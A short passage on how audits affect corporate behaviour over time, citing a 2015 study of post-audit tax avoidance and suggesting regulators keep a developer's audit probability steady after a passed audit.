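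An audit's effect on a company can also change over time. Jason DeBacker and colleagues reported in 2015 that American corporations gradually avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. The companies may have thought another audit unlikely at first and grown more worried as time passed. A regulator can discourage this by keeping a developer's chance of being audited the same in the year after it passes an audit.
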